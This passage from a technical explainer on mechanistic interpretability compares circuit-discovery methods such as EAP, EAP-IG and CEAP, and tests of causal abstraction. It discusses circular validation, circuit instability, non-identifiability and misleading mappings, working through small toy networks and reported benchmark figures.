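| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
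| Integer programming | not run | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not run |

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best. On IOI with GPT-2 small, integer programming, exact patching and two other methods tied for the lowest distance, 0.02. An average of four methods did best on MIB's other measure, which rewards circuits that strengthen the behaviour. The newer method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on both measures.

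The two kinds of test can also disagree. Exact patching has one of the best scores on IOI with GPT-2 small, but it does worse than random scores on a different network whose circuit is known. This shows that success on one test is weak evidence of success on the other. It doesn't prove that faithful circuits are wrong, because the networks differ and exact patching ran on fewer examples.

The distance score also gives little weight to small circuits. It is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 as the share of edges grows from 0 to 100%, so circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for 90% of the horizontal axis. Suppose a method's circuits fail completely with up to 2% of the edges, then improve steadily and are perfect from 5% on. Its score would be 0.02 + 0.03/2 = 0.035, which looks excellent in the table even though the method fails on circuits with 1% or 2% of the edges,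 the ones people hope to read.

### Swapping values between runs

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but an explanation should also cover what those parts compute. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by replacing an intermediate value in the algorithm, and the matching part of the network's state, with the ones produced by another input, then checking whether the two outputs agree.

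Mueller and colleagues use addition with a carry as an example. For 17 + 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5 to get 12, carries the 1, and adds it to 1 and 2 to get the 4 in 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we replace the carry in the first sum with this 0, the algorithm outputs 32. We then run the language model on both sums and, in the first run, replace the values of the features thought to hold the carry with their values from the second run. If the model outputs 32, it passes this trial. If it still outputs 42, those features don't control the carry. If it outputs 77, they probably hold the whole answer to the second sum.

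The score is the share of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm give the same output. The choice of pairs matters greatly. For example, 17 + 25 and 38 + 46 both have a carry of 1, so swapping the carry between them should leave the answer to 17 + 25 at 42. Swapping features that have no effect on the output would also leave it at 42.

A well-chosen pair of inputs can also separate two variables that usually change together. Suppose one multiple-choice question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. Another labels them M, N, P and Q, and the second is correct. If features copied from the second question into the first encode the answer's position, the model should answer B, but if they encode the letter itself, it should answer N.

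Distributed alignment search, the best general method in the original benchmark, learns directions in a hidden vector that make the swaps succeed. For the position of a multiple-choice answer, it matched the algorithm in 91% to 100% of swaps at the best layer of each of three models. For the carry, the best result of any method was 65% in Llama-3.1 and 44% in Gemma-2. Either the methods missed the carry, or the models don't use a single carry variable. The Haiku graph makes the second explanation plausible, because separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size could give the right sum without a carry variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

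A good match covers only the variables in the algorithm. The multiple-choice algorithm gets the position of the answer from a lookup table, so the test can't show how the model identifies the correct option.

If the search for a match is flexible enough, it can also create one. In the competition, one team let a small neural network transform the hidden vector during training. On questions about cities, this raised the share of successful swaps for a city's country from 58% to 70%, averaged over the layers of Llama-3.1. But Arad and colleagues warn that such a transformation might find variables that the model doesn't contain. A simpler version that used one fixed nonlinear function instead of the small network did equally well, which makes the extra flexibility hard to justify.

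### Circular validation

Any of these tests can become circular if the explanation is selected and evaluated with the same data or the same ablation. In an extreme case from the small network, a search with (2, 1) as the clean input and (0, 1) as the alternative leaves out both edges from x2, as in the earlier patching example. The remaining four edges output exactly 6, a faithfulness of 1, but this test cannot show that x2 is missing because x2 is 1 in both inputs. If the alternative is (2, 4), the missing edges carry a 4, which gives h1 = 0, h2 = 6 and y = −6. The empty circuit gives the same output, so the faithfulness is 0.

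MIB shows a milder form of this. It evaluates circuits by patching in values from alternative prompts. On IOI with GPT-2 small, EAP's distance score (lower is better) was 0.03 when it selected edges with the same kind of patching and 0.29 when it used averages. When the test compared edges directly with a known circuit, averages did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. Patching's large advantage in the first test therefore probably comes from matching the ablation used in the evaluation, not from finding more of the true mechanism.

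The simplest remedy is to test the circuit on new prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier studies had tested circuits on the examples used to find them. Their own IOI experiment used 200 examples for the search, another 200 for tuning and 36,084 for testing. MIB has a private test set, whose IOI prompts contain names and objects that the public ones don't. New prompts can expose a circuit that fits accidents of a few prompts, but not one that depends on the ablation, as in the small network, so the final test should also use a different ablation or different alternatives.

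Random circuits of the same size give a baseline. If 4 of 1,000 random circuits score at least as well as the one under test, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.005. This test is easy to pass, because a small random set of edges often has few complete paths from the input to the output. Features need similar controls. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

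In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues turned the requirements for a circuit into formal hypothesis tests. The circuit should perform as well as the full model, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and it should contain no redundant edges. Circuits built into synthetic models met these requirements, but those discovered in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees.

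## How far the extracted graph depends on the method

A network's weights determine its weight graph, except for how the nodes are labelled. A circuit also depends on the prompts, the alternative inputs, the scoring method and the threshold, so the same network and behaviour can yield several circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. Researchers want to know an edge's average effect over all prompts that could show the behaviour, but they can only average over the prompts they have.

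### How a threshold magnifies small differences

Suppose the clean input to the small network is (2, 1) and two alternatives are equally common: (0, 1), which changes only x1, and (2, 4), which changes only x2. A sample of ten input pairs might easily contain six of one kind and four of the other. The table shows the effect of patching each edge and the averages in two such samples.

| Edge | Alternative (0, 1) | Alternative (2, 4) | Average, six and four | Average, four and six |
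|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 | −9 | 0 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| x2 → h1 | 0 | −9 | −3.6 | −5.4 |
| x1 → h2 | +2 | 0 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| x2 → h2 | 0 | −3 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| h1 → y | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| h2 → y | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

If we keep edges whose average has an absolute value above 4, the first sample gives the circuit x1 → h1 → y and the second gives x2 → h1 → y. The Jaccard index measures their overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one circuit. Here it is 1/3, although the samples differ in only two of ten pairs. With enough data, both edges into h1 would average −4.5, and the circuit would include both.

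The edge from x1 to h1 has an effect of −9 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest, so the ratio of its standard deviation (4.5) to the magnitude of its average (also 4.5) is 1. Méloux and colleagues computed this ratio for the edges of GPT-2 small and found that it was often close to 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with EAP's estimates. At a ratio of 1, an average over 100 prompts is typically off by about 10%, enough to move edges near the threshold in or out of the circuit.

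### How much real circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by running EAP-IG on 100 resampled copies of each dataset. They made each copy by drawing prompts at random with replacement, so some prompts are repeated and others are missing. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

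| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Comparing years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
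| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |

The paper's averages are 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799, but the third leaves out verb agreement. On the five rows with results for all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Even the lowest values are far above chance, since two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share an edge only about once in 80 tries.

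Oddly, new datasets gave more stable circuits than resampled copies of an old one. On IOI with Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling test but only 15% in the test with new datasets. Some of the least stable circuits were therefore also poor explanations of the behaviour. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap in error, so the two tests may have differed in some other way, such as the size of the circuits.

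High stability can be just as uninformative. GPT-2 small's perfect stability score on verb agreement comes from circuits with a single edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only this one-edge circuit meets that threshold in the table.

Changing the settings can alter the circuit even more than changing the prompts. For comparing years with the Instruct model, one version of EAP-IG summed each edge's scores across prompts, patched in average values, and found a circuit of 28 edges. A second version took the median score, patched in values from the alternative prompts, and found a circuit of ten edges. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, respectively. On IOI, the overlap between two settings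 fell to 0.071, but every circuit there failed on at least 69% of prompts.

The circuits still had something in common. Across 330 circuits for comparing years in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, and only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A small set of reliable edges, surrounded by others that change with the settings, could produce this pattern. The Jaccard index would then understate how well the circuits agree, because it counts every edge equally.

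### A steadier way to score edges

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. An example adapted from their proof shows how their method, CEAP, corrects this. Component A's output changes most during the middle third of the path between the two inputs, when it has no effect on the behaviour:

| Part of the path | Change in A's output | Gradient | Product |
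|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

CEAP adds up the products and gives A a score of 2/3, which is its true effect. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 5/3 · 2/3, or about 1.11. If component B's output rises steadily by 3 and its gradient is always 1/3, both methods give B its true effect of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect.

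Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks components correctly whenever the behaviour is a sum of separate contributions, as in this example. In a transformer, contributions also interact, so the proof does not guarantee a correct ranking. Patching the edges left out of a circuit also moves the activations off the path on which the scores are based.

The tests compared CEAP and EAP-IG on verb agreement, indirect object identification (IOI) and comparing years, using GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, each method found a circuit for each of four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and the overlap was measured for all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The results are plotted for each template and circuit size, with no overall figure for the gain. CEAP's circuits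 were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so it did not gain stability by repeatedly choosing the same irrelevant edges.

### Different templates, different circuits

More data and better scores reduce sampling noise, but they can't remove variation that comes from the network itself. For example, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses almost separate circuits for two groups of sentence patterns. They also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and in Pythia-160M.

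Two differences may explain why the overlap here is near zero when the previous table shows 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The near-zero overlap comes from verb agreement, which the paraphrasing test left out. Wu and colleagues also compared circuits for single prompts, whereas a circuit averaged over a mixture of templates can look stable because the mixture stays the same.

They then tried the circuit from one prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", on a second prompt, "The teachers the parent". The two prompts' circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. For the second prompt, they measured the probability of verbs that fit the prompt minus the probability of verbs that fit its alternative, "The teachers the parents". The full model scored 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit 0.072, but the circuit from the first prompt scored −0.224, meaning it gave more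 probability to the verbs that fit the alternative.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express a task in endless ways. They suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, but researchers would first have to work out which prompts share a circuit.

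Sparser networks do not seem to solve the problem. In the weight-sparse transformers of Leo Gao and colleagues, circuits for different templates of a task about closing quotation marks in code had an average Jaccard index of 0.31, compared with 0.37 in a comparable dense model. Making the sparse models even sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks. The higher overlap might therefore mean that the remaining parts are used for more tasks, rather than that the network has merged its circuits for one task.

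Another kind of variation, large swings in relative error, is mostly harmless. On one verb prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a relative error of 0.27, and a larger circuit had a relative error of about 80. Such extreme values usually occur when the full model's effect is close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the relative error is 20, although the two effects differ by only 0.2.

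### Several explanations that all fit

Even a perfect measurement on every possible input may not be enough to identify a single explanation, a problem that Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They studied networks small enough that they could list many candidate explanations and check each one.

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons. They deleted every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

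A smaller made-up network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. For inputs a and b, let

- u = a + b
- v = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)
- y = 3u − 4v

| Inputs (a, b) | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two different descriptions match every row. In the first, u counts as "on" from 1 upwards, which makes it an OR gate, and v counts as "on" only at 1.5, which makes it an AND gate, so the output is "u and not v". In the second, u counts as "on" only at 2, which makes it an AND gate, and v counts as "on" from 0.5 upwards, which makes it an OR gate, so the output is "v and not u".

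Swapping values between runs distinguishes the two descriptions. If we run the network on (0, 0) but give u its value from (1, 1), y becomes 6, which we can count as 1. The first description predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. But such swaps did not leave a unique answer when Méloux and colleagues used them to test two algorithms on the XOR network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to neurons.

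The problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any one of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

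These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. If a circuit works, adding an edge that makes no difference often gives another circuit that works, and the study counts both. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove many duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more for finding out which algorithm the network runs.

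Unstable circuits in language models are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because some of the variation could disappear with more prompts or better estimates. The later study by Méloux and colleagues makes this distinction explicitly. Neither study shows how many distinct explanations a large language model's behaviour has.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Tests of causal abstraction usually look for an algorithm's variables in directions of a hidden vector, which is a linear mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, almost any network matches almost any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem allows any mapping that can be reversed, and it makes five assumptions:

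- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- different inputs always produce different hidden states
- in every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network solves the task

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because each hidden state belongs to only one input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input and assign the correct value to the algorithm's variable. After a swap, it can select a hidden state that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping acts like a huge lookup table, so a perfect match is not evidence of how the network normally computes.

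Networks with random weights are a good control because they have not learned any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on such networks. In a small MLP, one mapping matched an algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects in over 80% of swaps. In untrained Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, mappings matched an algorithm for IOI in 100% of swaps. The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded the order of the names.

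Linear mappings were more informative. In the largest Pythia model, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly only after full training, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. They were not entirely reliable, since they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model gave the right answer.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a suitable mapping. For an algorithm that copies its first input into a variable, even the flexible mappings matched only about 50% of swaps. In the IOI test, the mapping failed on names that weren't in its training data. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, alongside testing on a random network.

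### Restricting the mapping

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but do not think it makes the approach useless. For one fixed behaviour of one fixed network, they are willing to say that the network implements any algorithm with a suitable mapping, however complicated. But people usually want an explanation that also predicts what the network will do on new inputs, and Geiger and colleagues argue for tighter restrictions for this purpose.

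Suppose a network compares two shapes, compares two faces, and then decides whether the two comparisons gave the same result. If it has a general variable for "these two match", that variable should also work when arrows replace the faces, whereas a lookup table built from faces would have no entry for arrows. Geiger and colleagues consider restricting the mappings to linear ones a reasonable option, because later parts of a network can easily read linear information, but they expect the best restriction to depend on the system and the task.

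Linear mappings can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that joins two unrelated directions. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is −3 if the subject is "man" and 3 if it is "woman", but no later part of the network uses it. The network writes "are" if the second is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), so the network correctly writes "is" after both.

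Now suppose a mapping treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single variable. Copying this variable from the second sentence into the first adds (3, 3) to the hidden state, giving (0, 2), and changes the verb to "are". The swap moves information from a coordinate the network ignores into one it uses, so the network falsely appears to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural.

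Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, which learns directions for these swaps, found such features in language models on verb agreement and two-digit addition. The mappings were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high success rate is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of explanation, even with a linear mapping.

### What a GNN learns from extracted graphs

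If a GNN learns from circuits that another method extracted, unstable circuits limit the score it can reach. When two circuits of equal size have a Jaccard index of J, a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of each circuit's edges also appears in the other. The average index for resampled prompts is 0.561, so a GNN that perfectly reproduced the circuit from one sample would find only about 72% of the edges in the circuit from another sample, even though both came from the same network and method.

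Averaging the labels over many samples would reduce this noise, but it would not remove errors that the method makes every time, such as EAP's score of 0 for an edge into a neuron that starts out inactive. Repeating the extraction on the same pair of inputs would give a Jaccard index of 1 between runs, but every run could omit the same important edge. Test labels from the same method would contain the same error, so evaluating against them could not reveal it.

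The test data should therefore differ from the training data in more than the choice of prompts. One could train the GNN on circuits from EAP-IG and test it on circuits from exact patching or Edge Pruning. If its score fell much further than the overlap between the methods would predict, it would probably have learned biases specific to EAP-IG. Holding out whole templates would show whether it had only learned the circuits for certain sentence patterns. Graphs from randomly initialised networks would provide another control. If the GNN confidently found an IOI circuit in an untrained model, it would have to be responding to something other than a learned mechanism.

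When a GNN predicts something outside the graph, such as whether an answer is wrong, its labels do not depend on the extraction method. The GNN may also predict well from an unstable graph. CHARM, for example, did well with very few of its attention edges. But in that case, accurate predictions cannot show which extracted graph, if any, matches the network's mechanism.
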